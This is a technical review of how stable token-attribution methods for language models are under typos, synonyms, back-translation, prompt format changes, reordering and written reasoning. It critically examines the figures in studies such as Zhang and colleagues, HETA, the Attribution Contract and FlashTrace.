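The published rule, which matches words by position, seems inconsistent with the published results. Suppose the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in a 230-word review, and an edit deletes 11 words, or 5%. The top word keeps its position number only if all 11 deleted words come after it, which happens 8% of the time. Averaged over the three severities, deletion would then cause a flip in about 95% of cases, which alone would add 0.16 to an average over six edit types. Llama 70B's average on IMDB was only 0.115 with all six types included.

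Comparing the words by spelling does not fit the decoders' rate of about 15% for character edits either. A typo in the top word would then count as a flip, and for a five-letter word that happens in 44% of cases on average.

The first of the two remaining explanations is that the code tracked each word through the edit, so that "tedius" still counted as "tedious" and a word still counted as the same word after others were removed. That would be a sensible rule, but the paper does not describe it, and it has no obvious equivalent for text translated into German and back.

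The second explanation would undermine the main result. Ties go to the leftmost word, so the top word may have been at or near the start of the text in most decoder cases. If a decoder's label probability is 1.00 for the full text and, after rounding, for every shortened version, then all the scores are zero and the first word ranks first. The first word will still rank first after any edit that leaves the model equally confident, so the attribution is perfectly stable but uninformative. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the top word was the first word or how often scores tied, and either count would decide between the two explanations.

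The encoders' top word changed in about 3% of back-translation cases, compared with about 62% after character edits and 69% after shuffling. This is surprising because a round trip through German usually replaces several words and changes the length of a long review. The most likely reason is that the translated texts barely differed from the originals, either because the translation system reproduced them closely or the step sometimes failed. The paper does not report how much of the text changed. Back-translation also has no adjustable severity, so its three "severities" may be the same edited text counted three times, which would make 7,200 of the 64,800 cases repeats.

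The synonym figure raises the same doubt. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024), which used its own replacement rules, found substitutes for only about 16% of the words in film-review sentences and 18% of the words in tweets. At a severity of 20%, a program that skips words without synonyms may run out of candidates. It is also odd that moving a few words within a short window changed the encoders' top word more than twenty times as often as replacing words did.

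### Near-ties and confident predictions

The top word flips when another word's score passes it, so the flip rate depends on the gap between the top two scores. Suppose a classifier gives a review full of complaints a 99.9% probability of being negative. Removing "awful" lowers that probability by 0.0012, and removing "boring" lowers it by 0.0011. A typo elsewhere in the review that shifts either score by 0.0002 can change which word ranks first. If the top two scores in another review are 0.50 and 0.05, a shift of that size does not change their order.

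Zhang and colleagues consider whether such "peaked" confidence could produce their results. To check, they keep only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. But the review full of complaints passes this filter, since a label with 99.9% probability seldom changes. The filter removes mostly uncertain predictions and leaves the near-ties in place.

The near-ties come from redundancy. When ten words, such as "dull" and "tedious", all point to the same label, removing one changes little, and the classifier is confident for the same reason. Rounding can reverse the effect on stability, because near-ties make the top word easy to displace, but if rounding turns them into exact ties, the first word always ranks top.

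The top-five overlap suggests that many of the encoders' flips reordered the leading words. If the synonym edits and back-translations left the top five almost intact, the encoders' average Jaccard index for the other four types of edit must have been about 0.42, which corresponds to sharing three of the five words. The encoders' top word changed in about 69% of those cases. An interface that highlights five words would therefore have kept more of its explanation than one that shows a single word, though not all of it.

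To separate meaningful changes from near-ties, a study could report how far the top word led the second before each edit. It could also count flips only where that lead exceeded a stated threshold.

### Architecture, size and training

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a confound in their comparison of encoders and decoders. Their smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as their largest encoder. The decoders were also trained on far more text and classify by following a prompt. Any of these differences could explain the lower flip rates. Separating the effect of architecture from that of size would require small decoders or large encoders.

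A second problem concerns the encoders' labels. The share of cases in which RoBERTa's predicted label stayed the same rounds to 1.000 on all three datasets, so the label changed in at most one of the 3,600 cases on each. Those cases include texts that had lost a fifth of their words or characters. But Marjanović and colleagues fine-tuned the same RoBERTa model to 94.5% accuracy on SST-2 and found that its accuracy fell as they added noise.

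One would expect constant labels from an encoder whose final classification layer is untrained, because such a layer tends to give nearly every text the same label with nearly the same probability. Removing a word changes that probability by a tiny, arbitrary amount, so the "most important" word would change with almost any edit. Zhang and colleagues do not report any model's accuracy on the three datasets or say how they fine-tuned the encoders, although they write that encoders met the accuracy thresholds in their company's applications. Without accuracy figures for these datasets, the gap between 0.470 and 0.125 is weak evidence about encoders that a company would deploy.

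The comparison among the four decoders avoids this problem because they all follow the same procedure. Within the Llama family, the flip rate fell from 0.150 at 8 billion parameters to 0.083 at 70 billion, a drop of 45%, and it fell on every dataset. Within the Qwen family, doubling the size lowered the rate by 19%, but nearly all of that drop came from AG News. On SST-2, the rate fell only from 0.148 to 0.146. Larger models may flip less because they rely on evidence that survives an edit, or because they are more confident and produce more exact ties, and the flip rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

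The recommended models cost much more than BERT. Zhang and colleagues put the multiple at 636 for a 70-billion-parameter decoder and 64 for a small decoder. These multiples match the ratios of the parameter counts, so they are rough estimates, not measured prices.

In a further test of BERT on 180 SST-2 cases, the top word changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the encoders' instability does not depend on the attribution method. But they did not rerun LIME on unedited text, so some of the changes may come from LIME's random sampling. They also did not apply LIME to a decoder, so it is unclear whether the decoders' advantage holds for methods other than leave-one-out.

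### Random synonyms and searched synonyms

A flip rate of about 3% for synonyms can be consistent with the searches that changed explanations through synonyms for most texts. A search tries many substitutions and keeps the worst result, so it will often find even a rare change. The risk also differs between texts. Most flips would come from texts whose two highest-scoring words are nearly tied, while few edits would cause a flip when one word scores far above the rest.

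The measures also differ. Most searches counted changes anywhere in the ranking, which can change a great deal even when the top word stays the same.

Even so, 3% is probably too low as a general estimate for random synonyms. Random replacements had a visible effect on fine-tuned encoders in tests by Sinha and colleagues and in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, although neither result can be converted directly into a flip rate.

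### Earlier evidence from smaller models

Marjanović and colleagues ran a broad comparison of ordinary noise in 2024, on models that are small by current standards. They fine-tuned three encoders of 110 to 125 million parameters (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and two decoders of about 350 million (GPT-2 and OPT). The tasks were sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in tweets, and hate-speech detection. They applied seven kinds of noise to between 5% and 95% of the words:

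- inserting a random character
- replacing a character at random
- replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard
- rewriting the word in "l33t speak", which uses digits and symbols for letters
- substituting a related word
- replacing the word with the mask token
- replacing the word with the token for unknown words

The study compared four gradient methods: integrated gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the input with small random numbers added to the embeddings. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it calculates the gradient backwards through the network. The study measured stability as the Pearson correlation between the word scores with no noise and with noise in 5% of the words. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the scores and not only their order.

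Replacing words with related ones and adding keyboard errors changed the scores least. Mask tokens, unknown-word tokens and l33t speak generally changed them most, though this varied by model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, character edits changed the encoders' top word in most cases. The amount of noise explains much of the difference. Marjanović and colleagues altered one character in every twentieth word, while Zhang and colleagues altered between 5% and 20% of all characters. The results with lighter noise are a better guide to the effect of occasional typos.

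The stability values also include some unedited texts, because at 5% noise a sentence of fewer than 20 words again had no edits. Some substitutes were also poor. In one example, "artful" became "disingenuous", which turns praise into criticism.

Integrated gradients was the most stable attribution method on the three encoders, consistent with its lead over gradient times input in the adversarial searches. SmoothGrad was more stable on GPT-2 and OPT. But on those two models, its highest scores agreed poorly with the words human annotators marked as important, even before any noise was added. It may be stable there because its scores have little connection to the text.

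This study comes closer to separating the effect of architecture from that of size, since its decoders are only about three times as large as its encoders. Marjanović and colleagues found that the results varied with the combination of model and method, and they report no general advantage for decoders. This suggests that a decoder architecture alone does not make attributions stable. They left out models with billions of parameters because gradient methods would have required too much computation, so the study provides little evidence about models of that size.

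They also found that the kinds of noise that changed the explanations most tended to reduce accuracy most, so part of the change in the attribution scores reflects a real change in how the model handled the text.

### Active and passive sentences on a decoder

Back-translation is a loose test of paraphrase because nobody controls what it changes. A narrower test turns an active sentence into a passive one, such as "the dog chased the cat" into "the cat was chased by the dog". The content words stay the same, so an analyst can match them one to one. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* applied this test to Phi-3 Medium, a decoder with 14 billion parameters, and compared its new method with several others. This is the closest available test of rephrasing on a model of that kind.

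HETA scores each earlier token $x_i$ for its influence on one output token $x_T$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i\to x_T)=M_T[i]\,\big(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i\big)$$

The gate $M_T[i]$ estimates the share of the information reaching position $T$ through the attention layers that comes from token $i$, and the shares add up to 1. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. $I_i$ measures how much the model's prediction changes when the token is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 by default.

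The curvature term is meant to handle points where the gradient is zero although the input matters, such as the bottom of a parabola, but it does not help at every such point. The paper illustrates the failure of gradients with a function that is zero until $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 2 and then rises in a straight line. At (0, 0) the gradient and the curvature are both zero, so only a larger change to the input could reveal the dependence.

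The masking term is a relative of the leave-one-out score. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities $P$ for the full text and $P^{(i)}$ for the text with token $i$ masked:

$$I_i=\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^{(i)}(w)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $w$, so it can be large even when the target's probability has not changed. Suppose the model predicts "leaves" with probability 0.5, "roots" with 0.4 and "stems" with 0.1, and masking a word swaps the last two probabilities. The leave-one-out score for "leaves" is 0, but $I_i$ is 0.42. HETA therefore explains the model's whole prediction at that point more than it explains the chosen token. Its scores are also never negative, so they do not show whether a token made the output more or less likely.

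The active-to-passive test used stories from TellMeWhy, a dataset of short narratives with questions about why characters acted as they did. It measured the Spearman correlation between the rankings of matched tokens in the active and passive versions.

| Version of the method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.91 |
| Gate alone | 0.72 |
| Masking alone | 0.70 |
| Curvature and masking, no gate | 0.68 |
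| Curvature and masking, equal gate for all tokens | 0.61 |
| Curvature alone | 0.54 |

Full HETA also had a higher correlation than the rival methods in the comparison. Taken at face value, the lower rows show that attributions on a fairly large decoder can shift noticeably when only a sentence's grammar changes. Sampling error may explain part of the low value for curvature alone, since the method estimates curvature with random vectors. Rerunning the method on the unchanged sentence would show how large that error is.

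The description of the test omits how it handled words such as "was" and "by", which appear in only one version, and whether the model's answer stayed the same. The table's rows for masking alone and curvature alone are also hard to interpret. A separate experiment varied $\beta$ and $\gamma$ while keeping the gate, and its three results exactly matched those for masking alone when $\beta=0$ and those for curvature alone when $\gamma=0$. If the versions in the table had no gate, these were different calculations and should have given different numbers.

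Other numbers in the paper give reason for more caution. Its alignment score, Dependent Sentence Attribution, uses paragraphs with one relevant part and one irrelevant part. It scales the scores in each paragraph to add up to 1, then subtracts the total for the irrelevant part from the total for the marked evidence. With scores that are never negative, the result must lie between −1 and 1, but the paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. Either the researchers skipped the scaling, or their calculation differed from their definition in some other way. In the results for Llama 70B, several rival methods also each have the same score on three different datasets. Attention rollout, for instance, scores −1.48 on all three for one measure of faithfulness. These problems don't show that the active-to-passive correlations are wrong, but the correlations come from the same set of experiments. An independent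 replication would be stronger evidence than the reported difference between 0.91 and 0.72.

The paper has two further tests of stability that don't involve rewording. In the first, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings and measured how much each token's score varied. The average variation was 0.025 for full HETA, 0.022 for masking alone and 0.087 for curvature alone. These figures depend on the scale of the scores. HETA's gate spreads a total of 1 over all the tokens, so each score is small, and HETA would look more stable than a method with larger scores unless the researchers rescaled both.

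The second test varied the settings that control how the model samples its answers, such as temperature. HETA's results on three quality measures changed by less than 1%, and those of the other methods changed by roughly 2% to 5%. These are changes in averages over many texts, which can stay constant while the scores for individual texts change.

Similar methods look less stable in HETA's masking result than in the decoder results of Zhang and colleagues. Masking alone had a rank correlation of 0.70 after a purely grammatical change, while the decoders' top leave-one-out word changed in only about 2% of back-translated texts. Both numbers could occur if the top word stays the same while the minor words change order. The back-translations may also have hardly changed the text, or tied scores may have kept the first word on top. Computing the flip rate and the rank correlation for the same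 rewritten sentences, and printing those sentences, would show which explanation is right.

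## Changes to the prompt format and to the output being explained

Rewriting a user's sentence changes only part of a chatbot's input. The surrounding software adds a system prompt of general instructions, and sometimes worked examples or retrieved documents. It also inserts template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. As the model answers, the text it has already produced, called the generated prefix, becomes input too. Before testing whether an attribution is stable, the analyst must decide which of these parts may receive a score and which number the scores explain.

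### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen calls a full statement of these decisions an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the score, meaning the target score
- the conditioning, meaning what the analyst holds fixed
- the output, which may be one token or a longer stretch of text
- the process by which the model generates text, such as left to right
- the eligible features, meaning the pieces of input that can receive scores

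Holding a token fixed means leaving it in the input at its real value, never removing it or blending it with a baseline.

Nguyen illustrates the framework with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens are eligible for attribution, integrated gradients attributes "noir" mainly to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If the analyst holds the French words fixed and makes only the prompt eligible, most of the attribution goes to "black".

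Someone who sees the credit on "Le chien est" might conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. It could mislead a developer whose model adds a false statement to a summary, if an attribution gives most of the credit to the summary's own preceding words. The source document may still contain the passage that led to the statement, but finding it requires an attribution that can credit only the document's tokens.

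To measure how much eligibility matters, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 factual questions. The answers had at most 16 tokens. With every token eligible, the absolute scores were distributed as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Much of the template share went to the marker at the very start of the input. This marker is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention although it carries no content. The percentages also depend on which tokens the analyst counts. The question has 25% of the total, but 71% if the analyst leaves out the template and the prefix.

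Excluding the prefix from attribution changes the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as the scale of their scores. When Nguyen held the prefix fixed and repeated the calculation, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one. The top-five overlap was 0.56, so about half of the leading prompt tokens changed.

The ranking changes because integrated gradients moves all eligible tokens from the baseline to their real values at the same time. It gives 1/2 each to two words that have an effect only in combination, like "not" and "good", and also to two words that duplicate each other, like "dull" and "tedious". If one of the two words is in the prefix and the analyst holds it fixed, the prompt word's score rises to 1 in the first case and falls to 0 in the second.

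A fixed prefix can also mean that the prompt barely affects the token being explained. Once the model has written "Kr", the next fragment of "Krusty" is nearly certain whatever the prompt contains. Summing the log-probabilities of both fragments avoids this problem because the sum includes the log-probability of "Kr", which depends on the prompt.

Both rankings can be correct because they measure different things, but comparing them without noticing the difference can be misleading. According to Nguyen, the software packages Inseq and Captum typically allow attribution to the generated prefix, while the ContextCite method attributes the whole answer to the supplied context alone. Two audits of the same answer could therefore disagree only because they used different software.

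### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

Nguyen's comparison of target scores gave these results for each pair:

| Target scores | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Probability and log-probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The disagreement between probability and log-probability looks odd, because at any single input their gradients are proportional:

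$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p$ is the same for every token, so gradient times input gives the same ranking for both. Integrated gradients, however, averages over a path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(p)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 p(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $p(\alpha)$ is the output token's probability at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the real input. It changes along the path, so it stays inside the integral and gives more weight to parts of the path where the probability is high. The log-probability version doesn't have this factor.

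For example, suppose the probability rises from 0.0005 to 0.05 over the first half of the path, entirely because of word A, and from 0.05 to 0.80 over the second half, entirely because of word B. With log-probability as the target, A scores 4.6 and B scores 2.8, because A multiplied the probability by 100 and B multiplied it by 16. With probability as the target, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.75.

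The logit can give a different ranking even at a single point. If $z_w$ is the logit of vocabulary token $w$, the log-probability of the output token $y$ has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_i}-\sum_w p_w\frac{\partial z_w}{\partial x_i}$$

The subtracted term is the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. A prompt word that raises every logit equally therefore has a positive score when the target is the logit and a score of zero when the target is the log-probability. Raising every logit equally does not change any probabilities, so log-probability is the better target for explaining why the model preferred one token to the others. The choice between a probability and its logarithm is harder to justify, because few people who want an explanation have a reason to prefer one to the other.

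Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the log-probability of the whole response $r$ and also change what it means to remove a token. They keep the token's position in the prompt but average over every token that could stand there:

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{P(r\mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{v}B(v)\,P(r\mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ at position } \mu)}$$

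$B(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at that position, given the rest of the prompt. The sum includes the actual token, so the score cannot exceed $-\log B$ for that token. A word with a probability of 90% scores at most 0.11, however much the answer depends on it. If a rarer synonym has a probability of 5%, its limit is 3.0, so swapping in the synonym could raise the score sharply without changing the answer. Almost fully predictable template markers would score close to zero, whereas their share under integrated gradients is 36%.

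### Jumps between experts

OLMoE adds a numerical problem to these comparisons. When its router switches to other sub-networks, called experts, along the integrated gradients path, the target score jumps, and the gradients don't capture the jump. In an extreme case, the target score is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the rest. The gradient is 0 on both sides of the jump, so every token gets an attribution of 0 even though the target score rose by 1.

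Using more steps did not reliably narrow the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the target score. In Nguyen's tests on 60 questions, the median gap rose from 56% of that change with 20 steps to 121% with 50, then fell to 47% with 200. With the routing frozen, the gap fell steadily from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. However, the scores then explain a modified model, in which the experts that the router picked for the full input also process the partial inputs on the path.

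A ranking can still be useful when the gap is large. Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, and the target score fell faster than under random deletion for 91% of output tokens. In the reverse test, which restores tokens in that order, the ranking did better than random order for 78%. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with success in these tests (−0.26 and −0.22).

The jumps may cause part of the disagreement between target scores, which makes the correlations harder to interpret. Comparing the token rankings for one target score at 200 and 400 steps would show how much of the disagreement is numerical error.

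### Rewording and reformatting the prompt

A changed explanation counts as instability only if the answer stayed the same, and even careful rewording changes many answers. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, paraphrased about 600 multiple-choice science questions without changing the answer options. The accuracy of two models with about 7 billion parameters fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, so they must have changed their answers to at least that share of the questions. The true share is higher because some wrong answers became right.

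*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) presents gSMILE, a method that adapts LIME to generated text. It generates an answer to each of many altered versions of a prompt, measures how far each answer's meaning is from that of the original answer, and fits a linear model that predicts this distance from which words were altered. Dehghani and colleagues added a single token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after.

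| Model | Overlap after adding a token (Jaccard) | Standard deviation of a word's score between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.066 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.033 |

If the two sets are equally large, a Jaccard index of 0.45 means that they share about 62% of their words. That is a large change for one added token. But gSMILE generates new answers each time, and Dehghani and colleagues did not require the answer to stay the same. The reruns, which cover only one unchanged prompt, suggest that the differences between models may reflect variation between runs. GPT-3.5 had by far the steadiest scores in these reruns and also the highest overlap after the edit. Calculating the Jaccard index between reruns of all ten unchanged prompts would show whether the extra token had any effect.

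Dehghani and colleagues also print heatmaps for reworded prompts, as illustrations, not measurements. One set compares "What is the meaning of life?" with versions that ask for men's or women's perspective. For GPT-3.5, "women" gets more weight than "men". These versions ask different questions, so their explanations should differ. With only one heatmap per version, readers also cannot tell whether the difference in weight comes from gender bias or from variation between reruns.

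*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared two prompt formats on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter decoder. Both formats began with eight example questions with answers, but one also included a short explanation before each answer (chain-of-thought prompting). Wu and colleagues reworded 50 coin-flip puzzles and 50 mathematical word problems, changing the sentence structure but keeping the vocabulary. The gradient scores of the relevant words changed less after rewording when the examples contained explanations.

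Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes the scores more robust, but it also made the scores smaller. If a word's score falls from 0.40 to 0.20 after rewording in one format and from 0.04 to 0.02 in the other, it halves in both, but the absolute change is ten times smaller in the second. Comparing rankings, or dividing each score by the total, would remove this effect. They also compared averages over whole datasets and did not limit them to questions whose answers stayed the same.

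A model's internal features look more stable when a prompt is rephrased. These features are patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept, and *attribution graphs* trace an output through them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tracked such features across different phrasings of a prompt and found that a feature was most active on the same token in 85% to 98% of cases. This figure does not measure the stability of token attributions, because a feature can keep responding to the same word while that word's influence on the output changes.

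No one appears to have directly measured how attributions change under a different chat template, a reworded system instruction, or a new order of worked examples, though all three changes are common. Nguyen's 36% figure shows that one template receives a large share of the attribution, but not how the ranking would change under another template.

### Reordering options, passages and items

Reordering keeps all the words but changes how they interact. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) explains that the attention between two tokens depends on their positions as well as their content. In a decoder, each token takes in information only from earlier tokens, so moving an answer option from first place to last gives its tokens access to information from all the other options.

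Language models often change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% from reordering. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) conjectures that this happens when a model is unsure between its top choices and also favours certain positions. These studies measure answers, and no comparable test of attributions seems to exist.

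Such a test would need to define carefully what counts as an unchanged answer. If "Paris" moves from option B to option D, a model that still chooses Paris now writes "D". An analyst who keeps "B" as the target would be explaining the choice of a different city. Even the letter can be ambiguous, because tokenizers often have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space before it. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the choice between these tokens affected results more than shuffling the options did. *Bits or permutations?* also cites a comparison of first-token probabilities with the answer the model writes out. The two sometimes disagreed, and when they did, the written answer was more robust to reordering. An attribution of the letter's probability may therefore explain a choice that the model does not make in its text.

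In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) measured how attribution scores relate to passage order in systems that retrieve passages and add them to the prompt. They estimated Shapley values for ten short passages per question, using three decoders of 7 to 12 billion parameters and holding the original answer fixed while removing passages. They correlated the scores with an assumed importance that falls steadily from the first passage to the last.

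| Arrangement of the passages | Average rank correlation, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Five relevant, then five random | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Five random, then five relevant | −0.46 to −0.05 |
| Ten relevant, shuffled | −0.02 to 0.24 |

The ranges cover 18 combinations of dataset, retrieval system and model. The negative values imply that the assumed importance follows a passage's place in the prompt, since relevant passages at the end received high scores. Randl and colleagues conclude that the models do not favour early passages when the prompt is short and the order random. That is roughly right, but 17 of the 18 correlations for shuffled passages are positive, averaging 0.10, which points to a slight advantage for early passages.

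These are averages over many questions, and the model's answer to a question may differ between arrangements. A test of stability would shuffle the passages for one question, keep the orders that produce the same answer, and compare each passage's scores across those orders. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) used a similar filter for another purpose, reshuffling documents up to 200 times until the model reproduced a recorded answer. Its matched test set contains 1,144 of the original 4,720 examples, so such a filter may discard most of the data.

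When reordering the input changes a model's answer, the attribution should change too, because an attribution that ignored position would hide a weakness in the model. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels was more common. The order of the items should not matter, but every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders, and for some by about 90. The models generally did best when the items with the majority label came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle. For a subset of the models, gradient-based scores were also lower in the middle than at either end.

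### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model asked for 17 × 3 + 9 might write "17 × 3 = 51, and 51 + 9 = 60" before answering "60". If the analyst deletes "17" from the question but keeps the written steps, the model can still copy "60" from the last step, so "17" gets an attribution score close to zero. But if the question had contained a different number, the model would have written different steps and reached a different answer.

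Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, describe this as reasoning tokens absorbing the attribution. In a pilot test, they asked Qwen-3 8B to trace a value through a chain of variable assignments scattered across a text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to more than 90%. The proportion of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% of all input tokens by attribution was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first.

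A random ranking would have a recovery rate of 10%, so the attribution had become no better than chance at finding the evidence. Because the recovery rate ignores the reasoning tokens, rescaling the input tokens' scores would not have helped. The pilot used only one example, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Their remedy, FlashTrace, works backwards in several passes. The initial pass distributes the credit for the answer over the question and the reasoning. The next pass explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by the credit they have just received, and further passes repeat this. An input token's final score is

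$$w_{\text{final}}=w^{(0)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho_j\Big)\,w^{(k)}$$

where $w^{(k)}$ is the token's score in pass $k$ and $\rho_j$ is the share of the credit that went to reasoning tokens in pass $j$. Suppose the initial pass gives input word A 0.06, input word B 0.04 and the reasoning 0.90. When the next pass explains the reasoning, A gets 0.05, B gets 0.25 and earlier reasoning gets the rest. The final scores are 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105 for A and 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.265 for B. A ranks first if the analyst counts only direct influence on the answer, and B ranks first if indirect influence counts too.

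On the variable-tracking tasks, FlashTrace had recovery rates of 51% to 76%, while no rival method exceeded 25%. It is less clear that tracing back through the reasoning produced the improvement. Pan and colleagues varied the number of extra passes on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions. They measured how quickly the probability of the model's output fell as they removed the highest-scoring input tokens, with lower values meaning a faster fall. The value was 0.127 with no extra pass, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. These numbers show no improvement, although the paper says the extra pass "significantly improves faithfulness". A second measure improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. FlashTrace also explains the whole answer at once, while its rivals average over separate tokens, which may account for more of its advantage.

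*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also counts indirect influence, in models that take both images and text, using a table of every token's contribution to every later token. High scores for reasoning tokens still need careful interpretation. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* reports that only a small fraction of a typical reasoning text contributes meaningfully to the answer. In *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026), which studies models that match queries to images and text, some reasoning tokens had high integrated gradients scores for the correct match but also supported a close wrong match, so they helped explain why the correct match scored highly but not why it scored higher than the wrong one.

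Reasoning also complicates the requirement that the output stay the same. After a rewording, a model might calculate 10 × 3 + 7 × 3 + 9 and still answer "60". The attribution may then change because of a real difference in how the model reached the answer. Forcing the model to keep its original reasoning removes that difference, but the analyst then explains text that the model might not have written for the new prompt. Running the comparison with both the original and the new reasoning would show how much of the change in the scores comes from the new reasoning.

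## Telling an unstable method from an unstable model

When rewording an input changes the attribution but not the answer, the attribution method may be unreliable, or the model may have relied on different words to reach the same answer. Many papers conclude that the method is unreliable, but switching methods won't help if the model relied on different words.

### The similar-inputs argument

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out assumptions that tests of faithfulness usually leave unstated. One is the Prediction Assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows, they write, that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. In full, the argument has four premises:

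1. The two inputs are similar.
2. The model's outputs for them are similar.
3. If a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, its reasoning is similar in both cases.
4. Faithful explanations of similar reasoning are similar.

If the explanations nevertheless differ, at least one of them must be unfaithful.

Each premise can fail. People usually judge whether the inputs are similar, but a model may treat two words very differently even if a person would consider them interchangeable. "Similar outputs" often means only the same label, and a two-label classifier that chose labels at random would still repeat its label half the time. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence of similar reasoning when there are few possible outputs. Even when the reasoning is identical, faithful attribution scores can differ, as they do for the "dull or tedious" classifier, which applies one rule to every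 text.

Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers rely on the Prediction Assumption, but they don't endorse it. They consider it more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a vast number of inputs. They also expect every method to fail such a test somewhere, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose information. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness for a particular task or group of similar inputs, so a method might count as reliable for film reviews but not for question answering.

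### The same answer from different words

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested whether a model's reasoning can change while its answer stays the same. They needed to know which words a prediction used without relying on attributions, whose reliability was in dispute, so they trained a model in two parts. An extractor selects some of the words, about 20% for film-review sentences, and a classifier receives only those.

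They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible, counting a synonym as the same word as the original. For 31.8% of the sentences, replacing 10% of the words could make the model use none of the words it had used before. Replacing 20% raised this to 50.5%. The average overlap between the old and new selections, measured by an F1 score (maximum 1), was 0.32 with 10% replaced and 0.18 with 20% replaced. Two random selections of a fifth of the words would have an overlap of about 0.20.

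For many of these sentences, a faithful attribution would have changed completely, and a study based on the similar-inputs argument would have attributed that change to a flaw in the attribution method. But the result comes from a worst-case search, and the model had to select a few words and discard the rest. BERT processes every word and may rely on them more evenly. The experiment shows that a model's reasoning can change while its predicted label stays the same, but it doesn't show how much of the instability in ordinary classifiers comes from such changes.

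Ju and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by testing attribution methods on models trained to resist adversarial edits and by leaving out low-confidence predictions. The first suggestion may not help, because such training teaches a model to keep the same label when its input is edited but doesn't require it to keep using the same words. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, the BERT model trained this way had less stable attributions than the other models.

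### What an exact score establishes

A leave-one-out score is exact, and anyone can check it by deleting the word. Suppose a classifier gives both "The room was small and the staff rude" and "The room was tiny and the staff rude" a 95% probability of being negative. Deleting "rude" lowers the probability to 45% for the first sentence but only to 90% for the second. The score for "rude" is 0.50 in the first sentence and 0.05 in the second because the model responds more strongly to "tiny" than to "small".

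The score correctly reflects a difference in the model's behaviour, so the method is not unstable here. But the first score does not show that the model generally relies on "rude" in reviews of this kind. The deletion also leaves a broken sentence ending in "the staff", so an analyst may still object that the score measures the wrong thing.

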